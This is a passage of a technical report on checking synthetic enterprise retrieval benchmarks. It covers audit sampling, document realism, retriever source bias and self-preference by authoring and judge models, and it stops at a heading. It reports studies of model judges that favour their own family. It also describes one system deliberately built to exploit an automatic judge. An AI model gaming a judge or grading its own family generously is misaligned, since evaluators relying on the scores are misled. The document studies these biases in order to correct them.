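Rare question types need a larger share of the audit. A random 60 of EnterpriseRAG-Bench's 500 questions would include only two or three Completeness questions, where missing gold documents do the most harm. Harrow could audit all 20 Completeness questions and 60 of the other 480, but it would then have to weight the results. If it found six errors among the 20 and three among the 60, the unweighted error rate would be nine in 80, or 11%. But three in 60 suggests 24 errors among the 480, so the weighted estimate for the whole benchmark would be 30 in 500, or 6%.

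An audit detects wrong answers more reliably than relevant documents missing from the gold set, because auditors can find only what their own searches return. They should therefore also search with other words for the same thing, such as "gasket" for "seal", and read the documents around each gold document. Reading random documents would hardly help, since almost none would be relevant to a given question. The share of questions for which auditors find another relevant document is a minimum estimate of the share of gold sets that are incomplete.

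## Checking whether the documents resemble real ones

A generated archive can have correct gold answers and sensible questions and still look nothing like a company's files. Harrow is well placed to check this because it has real documents for comparison. Documents can be realistic in some respects but not others, so Harrow first has to decide which respects matter.

### Kinds of realism

Sutradhar and colleagues distinguish several kinds:

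- Causal realism means that events lead to other events in a sensible way, as the P4 leaks led to a new supplier.
- Statistical realism concerns quantities, such as the length of messages and sentences, how quickly people reply, and how much their styles vary.
- Conversational realism, which they call pragmatic, concerns what a message does beyond its literal content, such as committing the sender or closing a thread.
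- The last kind concerns which records survive. Emails persist and corridor conversations don't, so a realistic archive contains only traces of them, such as a message that begins "as we agreed at lunch".

*WinSyn* aims for causal structure and consistency, and Sutradhar and colleagues say that it does not explicitly account for statistical or conversational realism. That choice is reasonable for testing whether a system can explain a decision but less suitable for comparing retrievers, because keyword search depends directly on which words people use and how often.

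Zhang and colleagues argue that the realism a benchmark needs depends on its tasks. *SynthCorp* mostly tests whether an agent can find the right table and work out what a business term means, so they consider the values in the tables much less important than how the tables and documents fit together. They say this would change if companies used the simulation to make business decisions. By the same reasoning, Harrow's seal question depends a lot on whether engineers write "seal" or "gasket" and hardly at all on whether the pump prices look natural.

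### The comparison with Onyx

Sun and colleagues compared the EnterpriseRAG-Bench corpus with two others. The first is a subset of the internal data of Onyx, the company behind the benchmark. Onyx and the invented company both make AI software, so the subject matter is close. The second is BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with documents from the open web.

They converted the documents to embeddings and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. They report three averages:

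- Local similarity is the average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours, for 1,000 random documents. When it is high, many documents lie close to the right one, and a retriever should find it harder to pick that one out.
- Within-cluster similarity comes from sorting each corpus into ten groups of similar documents and comparing 1,000 random pairs from the same group.
- Cross-cluster similarity uses pairs from different groups. When it is high, even documents on different topics resemble each other.

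The last row of the table subtracts the third average from the second.

| | EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Onyx | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Within clusters | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Across clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Within minus across | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The first three rows support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that their corpus is structurally closer to Onyx than to the web. The gap between the second and third rows, which they take to show how cleanly topics divide, is clearly wider than the web's only for Onyx (0.20 against 0.09). The synthetic corpus has a gap of 0.11, much closer to the web's, although Sun and colleagues say that company data should have a wider gap than web data and that their figures show this. The choice of ten groups doesn't explain the synthetic corpus's small gap, since the differences between the corpora persisted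 when Sun and colleagues used anything from 5 to 50 groups.

The two rows can also be compared as a ratio instead of by subtraction. In the synthetic corpus, two documents in the same cluster are 78% as far apart as two from different clusters, if distance is taken as one minus the similarity. The figure is 69% for Onyx and 89% for the web, so the synthetic corpus is about midway between them. On either calculation, its topics are less distinct than those of Onyx, the one real company in the comparison.

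The biggest difference from Onyx is the cross-cluster figure, 0.50 against 0.36. At Harrow, this would mean that the canteen menu reads a little like a seal report. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to language models' difficulty with peripheral and off-topic material. This is plausible, but another cause may be that the prompts for both the core and the bulk documents included the same company overview. Someone with access to the Onyx data could test Sun and colleagues' explanation by removing the off-topic documents and measuring again. If the figure rose to about 0.50, their explanation would be right.

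They also argue that the missing material doesn't affect the main difficulty, because most systems easily discard peripheral documents, and that the benchmark therefore behaves like a larger corpus. The claim that peripheral documents are easy to discard seems right for a retriever that scores every document. It is less convincing for an agent, which may have to open a folder to find out that it contains only birthday notices.

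All three averages also depend on a single embedding model, the one Sun and colleagues used for their vector search. If that model represents company jargon too poorly to distinguish the P4 from the P9, it will place documents about the two pumps close together, and the archive will look crowded even if keyword search can easily separate them.

### The effect of corpus size

The matching local similarity of 0.83 is the best evidence that the corpus resembles a real one, but local similarity also depends on the number of documents. Adding documents can move a document's ten nearest neighbours closer but not further away.

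Sun and colleagues ran a scaling experiment on subsets of 5,000, 16,000, 50,000 and 160,000 documents and on the full corpus of 511,962. As the corpus grew, local similarity rose and Recall@10 fell for both keyword and vector search.

Their comparison omits the size of the Onyx subset. If the subset is smaller than the benchmark, a synthetic subset of the same size would score below 0.83. The generated documents would then be more spread out than Onyx's, and the benchmark might be easier than a real archive of equal size. If the Onyx subset is larger, the opposite holds. A fair comparison would use random subsets of equal size from both, with the same proportions of chat, email and tickets, at several sizes. Harrow could do this at 5,000, 16,000 and 40,000 documents.

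The scaling experiment also doesn't establish that crowding makes search hard. Any added document could take one of the top ten places, so recall could fall even if the added documents were no closer to the gold ones than the existing documents were. To separate the two effects, a builder would need corpora of the same size that differ in local similarity.

### Traces of generation

The artefacts that generation left in EnterpriseRAG-Bench could make the benchmark easier or harder. Sun and colleagues say this about the unrealistically focused chats, and it applies to most of the other artefacts too. However, the directions in this table were mostly inferred from how retrievers work rather than measured.

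| Artefact | How it could make search easier | How it could make search harder |
|---|---|---|
| Round or repeated timestamps | Documents with believable dates stand out | A system can't tell which of two versions is newer |
| Stock company names such as "ACME" | A gold document with an unusual name is easy to find | Several customers share a name, so the name no longer identifies one |
| Chats that never leave the subject | The whole thread contains words that match the question | Fewer documents are obviously irrelevant |
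| Flattened formats, with no quoted replies or embedded tables | Nothing is hidden in a table or an attachment | Cues such as reply structure are gone |
| Files outside the expected folders | Little effect | An agent looks in the wrong place |

An artefact that affects all documents equally may change every system's score without changing their order. Artefacts that are more or less common in the gold documents than in the background documents are more dangerous, because systems can use them as a shortcut. Harrow could look for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier to pick out the gold documents without seeing any questions. If it does much better than chance among documents of the same type, the gold documents differ from the others in something besides the answer.

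A builder can fix some of this. Flynt labels the simulated employees' off-topic chats as a separate type in the event log, so a builder can run the same questions with and without the chats and measure how much they affect the results.

### Lengths, words and timing

The easiest check is to compare simple counts, such as email length, between the generated and real archives. These counts change even when the model is given the original to work from. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025), GPT-4 wrote a variant of each of several hundred real Enron emails, and the variants were longer and more formal on average. Longer emails give keyword search more words to match.

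Harrow should compare whole distributions, separately for each type of document. An average can hide the difference between an archive in which every chat thread has 80 words and one in which most have 5 and a few have 2,000. For vocabulary, it could count how many words occur in only one document, and how many different names people use for the same part. The second count takes more work but is probably more informative about retrieval.

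Timing is harder to get right. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared simulated email traffic with real mail from Enron and from the IETF, which sets internet standards. Each simulated person had a professional profile and 32 days of real email history. The individual messages were plausible, but after a while the simulated people no longer started conversations and the traffic died out. The simulation also did not accurately reproduce how often two people write to each other. Its error on that measure was 0.44, compared with 0.17 for a network whose links the researchers had shuffled at random.

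Miao and colleagues prevented the collapse by having about a tenth of the people send real messages from the archive, but the others then wrote too much. They got better results by using a statistical model fitted to the real mail to set when each person was active. In that model, each message temporarily raises the chance of another from the same person. The error for two-way contact fell from 0.31 to 0.11, and the error for the weekend drop in traffic fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Both methods needed real mail, so they don't close the reality gap.

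In Zhang and colleagues' checks on *SynthCorp*, the top fifth of customers account for only 29% to 34% of activity in the three simulated coffee businesses, compared with 73% in real panels of consumer-goods buyers. The simulation picks customers evenly unless the user describes a more concentrated pattern. If nobody specifies that one customer sends a third of Harrow's complaints, a search for that customer's complaints will have far fewer similar documents to sort through than it would in reality.

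A mismatch can also come from a problem with the reference data. Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated bank with a real Czech bank from the 1990s. The share of transactions at weekends was nearly the same, at 28.3% and 29.1%, but about 44% of transactions would have to change type for the two mixes to match, partly because card payments are routine in the simulation but were rare at the real bank. A generated archive for 2026 might likewise look unrealistic next to the Enron emails just because the emails are much older.

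### Classifiers and blind reviewers

Counting reveals differences only in the features someone chose to count. A classifier trained on labelled real and synthetic documents can find other differences without being told what to look for. If it labels only about half of a balanced test set correctly, it has found nothing that distinguishes the two kinds of document.

The result depends on what the classifier can detect. Suppose Harrow's ticket table has one column for the pump and one for the fault, and someone shuffles the faults. The table still contains the right number of P4 tickets and the right number of leaks, but the P4 no longer leaks more than other pumps. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, point out that a popular linear test can hardly tell such a table from the original, while a classifier built from decision trees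 can. Similarly, a text classifier that only counts words couldn't detect that the minutes contradict the ticket.

Gruenbaum and colleagues had no real company to compare with, so they wrote 28 statistical checks and a detector for known signs of generation, such as timestamps that advance in identical steps. Over successive revisions, the average score of 23 generated companies rose from 60.3 to 99.1, and the share of records that the detector flagged fell from 55.2% to zero. However, the generator takes its statistics from the same table of targets that the checks use, so a high score mainly shows that the generator hits its own targets. The scores held up on a random seed that the developers had not used for tuning, but changing the seed doesn't test whether the targets are correct. Three of the thirteen targets are estimates with no source.

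People can also try to tell generated documents from real ones. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people who work in meeting transcription. They saw pairs of excerpts, one from a real meeting and one generated, and were asked which was generated. They were right in 56.3% of 378 trials, somewhat above chance. When the generated excerpts came from a simpler method, they were right in 79.6% of 54 trials.

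Porada and colleagues had one model revise each generated transcript for up to five rounds, stopping once a second model could no longer tell it from a real one. The second model had to come from a different developer. When a single Claude model played both roles, it typically accepted the first draft despite obvious signs that it was generated, such as tidy recaps and no abandoned topics. Benchmark builders therefore may not be able to rely on the authoring model to judge whether its own documents look real.

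The excerpts were only 150 to 300 words long, too short to show whether a whole meeting runs too smoothly. Porada and colleagues also gave 100 full transcripts, half of them generated, to GPT-5.4, which called 91 of them real. They don't treat this as independent proof of realism, because the model tended to call everything real. When the human reviewers were right, they often mentioned overly explicit agendas, people rarely talking over each other, and unusually clean changes of topic.

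Results also depend on the instructions to reviewers, including whether they may abstain. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a test of systems that extract data from documents, asked six volunteers to pick the real customer page from a pair and allowed them to abstain. They picked the real page 37.9% of the time, which the paper calls reasonably realistic because it is well below the 50% expected from guessing. But a reviewer who can tell the difference quite well could score about the same. Someone who abstains on half the pairs and gets three quarters of the rest right scores 37.5%.

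Harrow's employees would be better judges than strangers, because they know how their colleagues write. They would also recognise those colleagues' names, so Harrow would have to put invented names in both sets. Harrow should show the judges whole threads, require a choice for every pair, and ask for the reason. With 100 independent pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The reasons may be more useful than the score, because a builder can use a comment like "nobody here writes minutes like that" to improve the documents.

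### Fidelity scores

Several scores summarise how close two collections are. *SynAE* compares synthetic tasks with real ones using nearest-neighbour precision and recall. Precision is the share of synthetic items that lie close to some real item, and recall is the share of real items that lie close to some synthetic one. *SynAE* also uses a Fréchet distance, a single number that measures how much two sets of embeddings differ in their averages and spread.

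Precision and recall separate two faults, so they are more informative for a builder than a single distance, which would show only that the archives differ. If 30% of Harrow's real archive consists of birthday notices, lost keys and jokes, and the generated archive has none, precision could be near 100% while recall is at most about 70%.

Such scores need a baseline, because two samples of real documents also differ. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which generates expert conversations, scores one set of real conversations against another and uses the result as the baseline. Harrow could do the same with two random halves of its archive. It could then compare two different years to see how much a real archive changes over time.

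Fixed thresholds are less reliable. *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026) lists rules of thumb for tables that rate scores of 0.90 to 0.99 as excellent and scores below 0.60 as poor, but notes that there is no consensus. It also warns that a score of 0.99 or more may mean the generator has memorised real records. Memorisation would be a worse problem than a low score for a company that wants to publish its benchmark.

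### Why resemblance doesn't establish transfer

Suppose Harrow copies its real archive but, in the 500 documents that answer its test questions, replaces "gasket" with "shaft seal" wherever the question says "shaft seal". Almost 99% of the archive would be unchanged, and the rest would still read naturally. Document lengths, clusters and fidelity scores would barely change, and a classifier or an employee probably wouldn't notice the difference. But keyword search would find documents it used to miss, while vector search would improve much less, so their ranking could reverse.

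In *SynthWorlds*, for example, the renamed documents made retrieval worse, but a check on document lengths or topics would have shown little difference from the originals.

Tests of resemblance describe the collection as a whole, while the result of a search depends on a few relevant documents and the ones most easily confused with them. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) make a related objection that similarity scores for training data treat a dataset as one distribution and overlook how individual samples behave. Company questions are often about rare details, such as one seal on one pump, and these are especially easy to lose in synthetic data. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding that the best generators of synthetic tables recover only about 40% of rare values.

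A corpus can also fail these tests and still rank systems correctly. A classifier might identify every generated document by its timestamp format, which makes no difference to a retriever that ignores timestamps. So a failed test is a reason to find out what distinguished the generated documents from real ones, and to fix it if any candidate system could be using it.

Repeated use of a synthetic corpus also risks overfitting. *MiniCorp* (2026), which simulates a company and its market, uses the term "simulator overfitting" for agents that learn regularities of the simulation that don't exist in real markets. Similarly, a vendor that tunes its retriever on one synthetic corpus for months could fit it to patterns that real company documents lack, even if the synthetic documents looked realistic at the start.

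*Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022) lists statistical and detection tests as one way to evaluate synthetic data, and checking whether systems rank the same on synthetic and real data as another. Hollywood, a synthetic film database also described in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, is closer to the second approach. It is presented as realistic because a database's query planner goes wrong about as badly on it as on the real film database. Harrow could do something equivalent by checking whether its three candidates make the same kinds of mistake on generated documents as on its own.

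## Checking whether the test favours systems related to the authoring model

Suppose two of the products Harrow is considering differ mainly in their answering model, and one of those models comes from the developer whose model wrote the benchmark. If that product wins by four points, it may be better, or the test may have suited it. Language models can tilt a comparison by three separate routes:

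- The authoring model may write questions that its relatives find easy, or gold answers containing mistakes that its relatives share.
- A retriever may prefer machine-written text to text written by people.
- The judge model may be more generous to systems that resemble it.

### Questions and answers that suit the author's relatives

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, proposed a measure of this advantage called the bias factor. They had six models write their own versions of six datasets for tasks such as recognising what a user wants or finding names in a text. They then tested all six models on all the versions.

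A model's raw score on its own test says little, because some models write easier tests than others. The bias factor therefore takes two steps:

1. For each test, subtract the average score of all the models from the score of the model in question.
2. Take the result for the model's own test and subtract its average result on the other models' tests.

A positive figure means the model does better on its own test than its results elsewhere would suggest. Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones don't, but the published figures barely support this. Roig repeats the conclusion as a reason for building RIKER from templates. The table shows averages recalculated from the six datasets, because the published figure for the larger Llama model (-0.095) is a sum, not an average.

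| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 | +0.020 |
| Llama 3 | -0.016 | -0.035 |
| Mixtral | +0.016 | +0.062 |

Only the Mixtral models fit the claim, and much of the smaller model's figure comes from a single dataset of tweets. Without that dataset, the figure would fall to 0.030.

Later studies found that large models also score relatively higher on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then take their own and each other's. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven, and compared this ratio with the one on human-written tests. The ratio was higher on a model's own test, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with average accuracy on the human-written mathematics test would therefore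 typically score about 10% above average on its own.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause. A model's advantage was 0.021 when it only reworded the human mathematics questions, 0.025 when it chose the questions but another model reworded and answered them, and 0.092 when it supplied only the answers to human questions. Most of the advantage therefore came from wrong answers in the key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and gets credit for it.

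This is fairly good news for Harrow, because answers computed from an event log can't contain such mistakes, and a model that reads an answer off the April minutes should make fewer than one that solves a mathematics problem. Harrow can also have a second model from another family check the gold answers. Yuan and colleagues went further. They had several models reword each other's questions and correct each other's answers, then combined the tests, which raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

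*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. It compared the rank each model gave itself, from 1 to 3, with the average rank the other two gave it. A negative difference means that the model favours itself.

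| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts, with an unrelated program scoring | -0.124 | -0.239 | -0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | -0.261 | -0.294 | -0.550 |

When a model both wrote and graded the test, it ranked itself first on average. The effects of writing and grading therefore compound, and for Claude most of the combined effect came from grading.

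Xu and colleagues link the problem to languages that the models write poorly, where each model reuses its own narrow stock of phrases. They report that it nearly disappears for open-ended chat prompts in English, which is true of Gemini (-0.018) and Claude (0.005). GPT-4.1, however, still scored -0.205, almost the same as its -0.218 for prompts in Bemba. The three models also ranked much weaker models consistently, except that GPT-4.1 favoured one of these. Family advantage therefore matters mainly when the candidates perform similarly, as the finalists in a purchase usually do.

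### Retrievers that prefer machine-written text

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers based on vector similarity rank passages written by a language model above human-written passages with the same meaning. They called this source bias. Later work confirmed the effect but overturned the view, held by many researchers, that it is a general property of such retrievers.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, first reproduced the original result with four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They then tested one of the four, Contriever, as it was before that training. On a set of scientific claims, its top result was the human-written version of the correct passage for 27.7% of queries and the machine-written version for 22.7%. After training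 on MS MARCO, the preference reversed, and the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

A broader study by Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, had similar results. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though not always significantly. General-purpose embedding models, which companies are more likely to use, varied widely. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12.

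Huang and colleagues argue that retrievers favour machine-written text because passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same way, so a retriever that learns to rank passages with these features higher will also rank machine-written text higher. When they trained retrievers with irrelevant examples closer in style to the relevant ones, the preference shrank from -0.097 to -0.023, on a scale where -1 means that all the top results are machine-written.

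The effect of fluency itself is less clear. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was tiny (at most 0.033 in absolute value). Xion and Nejdl found that a measure of fluency taken from the retriever itself predicted relevance hardly better than chance. Both studies nevertheless trace the preference to training data.

This preference has little effect in a fully generated corpus because every document is machine-written. It could still matter if the gold documents are more polished than the rest, which might happen if the builder generates them more carefully. The greater danger is in mixed corpora. If Harrow added 400 generated documents containing the answers to its 40,000 real ones, a retriever with this preference would find them too easily. The same retriever would do too badly if Harrow instead surrounded real gold documents with generated distractors. Keyword search hasn't learned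 this preference, so comparing it with the retriever would be unfair in either case.

Harrow could test for this by having a model reword 100 real gold documents without changing the facts or key terms, then comparing how highly each retriever ranks the two versions. One authoring model should be enough for a first check, because retrievers seem to respond to something common to machine-written text. Huang and colleagues calibrated their correction for this preference on text from Llama 2, and it also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 tests with text from the unrelated Qwen3.

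### What GPT-4 did to scores as a judge

Rahmani and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of favouritism in retrieval scores. They used data from the 2023 Deep Learning track of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. Of the track's 82 queries, 51 were real, 18 were written by GPT-4 and 13 were written by T5, an older model. Both human assessors and GPT-4 graded the retrieved passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The submitted systems used GPT models, T5 models, both or neither.

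The study uses two scores, and both are higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top. Suppose Harrow's assessors give the April minutes a 3, the ticket a 2 and everything else 0, and a retriever returns the minutes, the purchasing guide and the ticket, in that order.

- NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) divides each grade by log₂(1 + rank), adds up the results and divides by the total for the best possible order. The retriever gets 3/1 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The best order would get 3/1 + 2/1.58 = 4.26, so NDCG is 4/4.26 = 0.94.
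- MAP (mean average precision) treats documents as simply relevant or not. At the rank of each relevant document, it takes the share of results so far that are relevant, which here is 1/1 for the minutes and 2/3 for the ticket. The average is 0.83, and MAP is the mean of such averages over all queries. A relevant document that the retriever misses counts as zero.

Rahmani and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model to 5,740 scores, one for each combination of 82 queries, two kinds of judge and 35 submissions. The model estimates how the score changes with the judge, the type of system and features of the query and documents. It gives each submission its own baseline so that differences in quality between systems don't distort the comparison. Its interaction terms test whether GPT-4 raises some systems' scores more than others', so the model can distinguish a judge that scores all systems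 generously from one that favours systems related to it.

| Effect of GPT-4 as judge | NDCG | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| General increase | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| Extra for GPT-based systems | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |
| Extra for T5-based systems | +0.008 (not significant) | -0.001 (not significant) |
| Extra for systems using both | +0.003 (not significant) | -0.027 |
| Extra for queries written by GPT-4 | -0.040 | +0.026 |

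The leniency is much larger than the favouritism. The pattern is also inconsistent. A judge that favours GPT should presumably also favour systems that combine GPT with T5, but this one marked them down on MAP. The effect on GPT-4's own queries changes sign between the two scores.

The general increases are hard to interpret because the statistical model lets GPT-4's effect vary with features such as query length. They therefore apply only to a system that uses neither GPT nor T5 when all those features equal zero. Rahmani and colleagues don't report whether they centred the features. If they entered length as a plain word count, the 0.069 increase on MAP would shrink by 0.011 per query word and disappear for a query of average length (about seven words), before any effect of document length. The additional increase for GPT-based systems doesn't have this problem. But the model has no separate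 baseline for each query, so it treats 35 submissions' scores on one query as more independent than they are, and its p-values are probably too small.

The statistical model also has no term for GPT-based systems answering queries written by GPT-4, so it tests for bias from the judge but not from the model that wrote the queries. The study's only evidence of the second bias is its scatter plots, in which Rahmani and colleagues see GPT-based systems consistently favoured on GPT-4's queries.

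*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by largely the same team on the same data, reported "little to no bias" towards systems related to the authoring models, although all types of system scored higher on the generated queries. *SynDL* (2024), which extended the TREC data with more GPT-4 labels, found that GPT-based systems did not rank higher under those labels. The earlier and later findings conflict less than they seem to, because an advantage of 0.032 is hard to see in a scatter plot and would rarely change the order of systems that are far apart. There were also only 18 GPT-4 queries, which experts had picked from 49, so a weak advantage for systems related to GPT-4 could easily have gone unnoticed.

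The earlier paper's counts also show that the leniency comes from passages that assessors marked as irrelevant. The real queries had 8,125 such passages, and GPT-4 gave 44% of them a higher grade.

### Whether a judge can grade systems as good as itself

Some researchers object on principle to using models as judges. They argue that judging a document's relevance is the same task as ranking it, so a judge model's scores can only measure how closely a system agrees with the judge. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, trace this concern to several earlier papers. In one of these, Faggioli and colleagues warn that a model used for both tasks might get a perfect score.

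A judge model can rank a worse retriever above a better one if the worse one shares the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge labels 90% of documents correctly, and a new retriever gets 95% right but makes unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. A retriever built on the judge model, with the same mistakes, would agree with it 100% of the time and so rank first, despite being right on only 90% of documents.

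Balog and colleagues found that judge models significantly favoured rankers based on language models and had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems. In a preliminary test, they found no sign that AI-written text biased the judges. They also describe an experiment in which Clarke and Dietz entered a TREC competition with a system they had built to exploit the automatic judge. The system came fifth under that judge and 28th under human assessors.

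One defence of judge models is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) makes this argument, citing a study by Zheng and colleagues that found over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human evaluators. It also uses only three grades, because another study found that a judge with a ten-point scale could reliably tell only three levels apart. This is a good argument for using a judge to separate good systems from bad ones, but a judge that disagrees with people up to 20% of the time could easily create a four-point gap if its errors favour one side.

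Another reply is that users can keep checking the judge. According to Balog and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. Bing chose the prompt that best matched feedback from real searchers, and regularly compares the models' labels with those of trained assessors. This answers the objection better, because the human labels can show when a system has become better than the judge.

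Evaluators can also correct the scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's rates of true and false positives to estimate a system's quality. But a correction can remove favouritism only if it uses separate rates for each system. Suppose two systems both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either. If it accepts 5% of one system's wrong answers and 20% of the other's, they will score 59% and 65%. A correction based on the judge's average error rates would leave most of that gap.

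The objection is weaker for a benchmark with gold answers, because checking whether "Velda" matches the key takes less skill than finding the minutes. A judge can grade systems that are better than itself, as long as the key is right and the judge follows it. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 writes and grades the answers for all three baselines, so any bias towards its own style should largely cancel out when they are compared. It wouldn't cancel out in a comparison with a product that uses a different answering model.

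*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which generates CVs to test hiring software, recommends using authoring and scoring models from different families. This prevents both models from favouring the same family, but each may still favour systems from its own. Harrow would do better to choose a scoring model unrelated to any candidate.

### A crossed design

The most direct way to check for a family advantage is to have models from several families write the questions and models from the same families answer them. Harrow could use three families, A, B and C. Each authoring model writes 200 questions from the same documents with the same instructions. Each answering model then answers all 600 with the same retrieved documents, and a judge from a fourth family grades the answers. The invented results below show the percentage of correct answers.

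| Questions written by | Model A answers | Model B answers | Model C answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **76** | 73 | 68 | 72.3 |
| Model B | 60 | **69** | 58 | 62.3 |
| Model C | 65 | 68 | **69** | 67.3 |

Each model scores highest on the questions it wrote, so a company that tested systems with only one model's questions would always choose a system related to that model. Model A's questions are also easier than the others, so its score of 76 on them doesn't by itself show an advantage.

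The bias factor removes the difference in difficulty. Model A scores 3.7 points above the average on its own questions and 2.3 points below it on B's and C's, so its bias factor is 3.7 - (-2.3) = 6 points. The bias factors for B and C are also 6 points.

Harrow can rank the models by comparing each pair on the questions that neither of them wrote. On C's questions, B beats A by 3 points. On B's questions, A beats C by 2, and on A's questions, B beats C by 5, so the order is B, A, C. Averaging each model's results over all three authors gives the same order, with scores of 70, 67 and 65, because each model has the same advantage once, on the questions it wrote. A model from a fourth family would not have this advantage, so its average would be about 2 points too low relative to the others.

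With 200 questions per author, the margin of error for one family's bias factor is about 6.5 points either way if the models' mistakes are independent, and less if they tend to fail the same questions. An advantage of 6 points could therefore be due to chance. The average of the three bias factors is more precise, with a margin of about 4.6 points, and easier to interpret, because each family's bias factor partly reflects the other families' advantages. If family A had a real advantage of 6 points and the others had none, the bias factors would be 4, 1 and 1.

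Harrow can check the judge route by having models A, B and C also grade the same 1,800 answers. Since the answers stay the same, any change in a model's relative score comes from the grading. If A leads B by 3 points under the unrelated judge and by 7 when A is the judge, A's grading adds 4 points to its lead.

A bias factor doesn't show what caused the bias. Given Yuan and colleagues' results, Harrow should first look for questions that only the system related to the authoring model got right, and check their gold answers by hand. The design above varies only which model writes the questions. To test for bias from the documents, Harrow would need each model to generate a small corpus from the same scaffold, perhaps 1,000 documents each.

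If all of Harrow's candidates used the same answering model, most of this work would be unnecessary, because any advantage from being related to the authoring model would be the same for each. The file-exploring agent would be a partial exception. A language model also chooses its search terms, and a model related to the authoring model may be better at guessing the words used in the documents.

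## Testing whether rankings hold when generated questions replace real ones

Harrow could keep its real documents and generate only the questions. To test whether this would lead it to choose the right product, someone has to run the same systems on generated and real questions and compare the rankings. Several teams have done this, all with real documents.

Most of these studies report Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a fraction (1 − tau) / 2 of system pairs in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.8 means they disagree about one pair in ten.

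### A large test on web search

The 2024 paper by Rahmani and colleagues was the first large test. It used the 2023 TREC data, for which GPT-4 and the older T5 wrote queries about passages drawn at random from a web collection. Professional assessors looked through 97 of these queries and kept 31. They dropped queries that seemed unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. The team then ranked 31 search systems by NDCG on the generated queries and compared the result with the ranking from 51 real queries. The real queries always had human relevance labels, while the labels for the generated queries varied:

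| Labels for the generated queries | Tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.815 | 9% (43 of 465) |
| GPT-4 | 0.857 | 7% (about 33) |
| Only the source passage counts as relevant | 0.157 | 42% (196) |

GPT-4's labels worked about as well as human ones, although the two often disagreed about individual passages. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was only 0.26 on the generated queries. Averaging over many passages and queries removes much of this error, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every system doesn't change their order. Tau was slightly higher with GPT-4's labels, but the difference comes from about ten pairs of systems, too few to show that those labels are better. Replacing only the labels had a similar effect in *STCALIR* (2026), a collection for Algerian legal search, where tau was 0.82 to 0.89 for 11 systems.

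Counting only the source passage as relevant made the comparison unreliable. About one in nine random orderings of the 31 systems would match the real ranking at least as well as the resulting ranking did. The assessors had graded about 40 passages per generated query as highly or perfectly relevant, so a system that ranked a different good passage first got no credit for it. The problem would probably be smaller for a question about Harrow's seal, which has far fewer good sources than a typical web query.

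The good results also depend on the assessors, who rejected two thirds of the generated queries. The results therefore support using generated queries that professionals have selected, but not a model's unfiltered output. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), written by the track's organisers, adds that results on all 82 queries are very close to those on the real queries alone, but this is weaker evidence because 51 of the 82 are the real queries.

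In their 2025 follow-up, Rahmani and colleagues said they knew of no other collection with both human and generated queries and labels. This makes the full design hard to repeat elsewhere.

### A test at a software company

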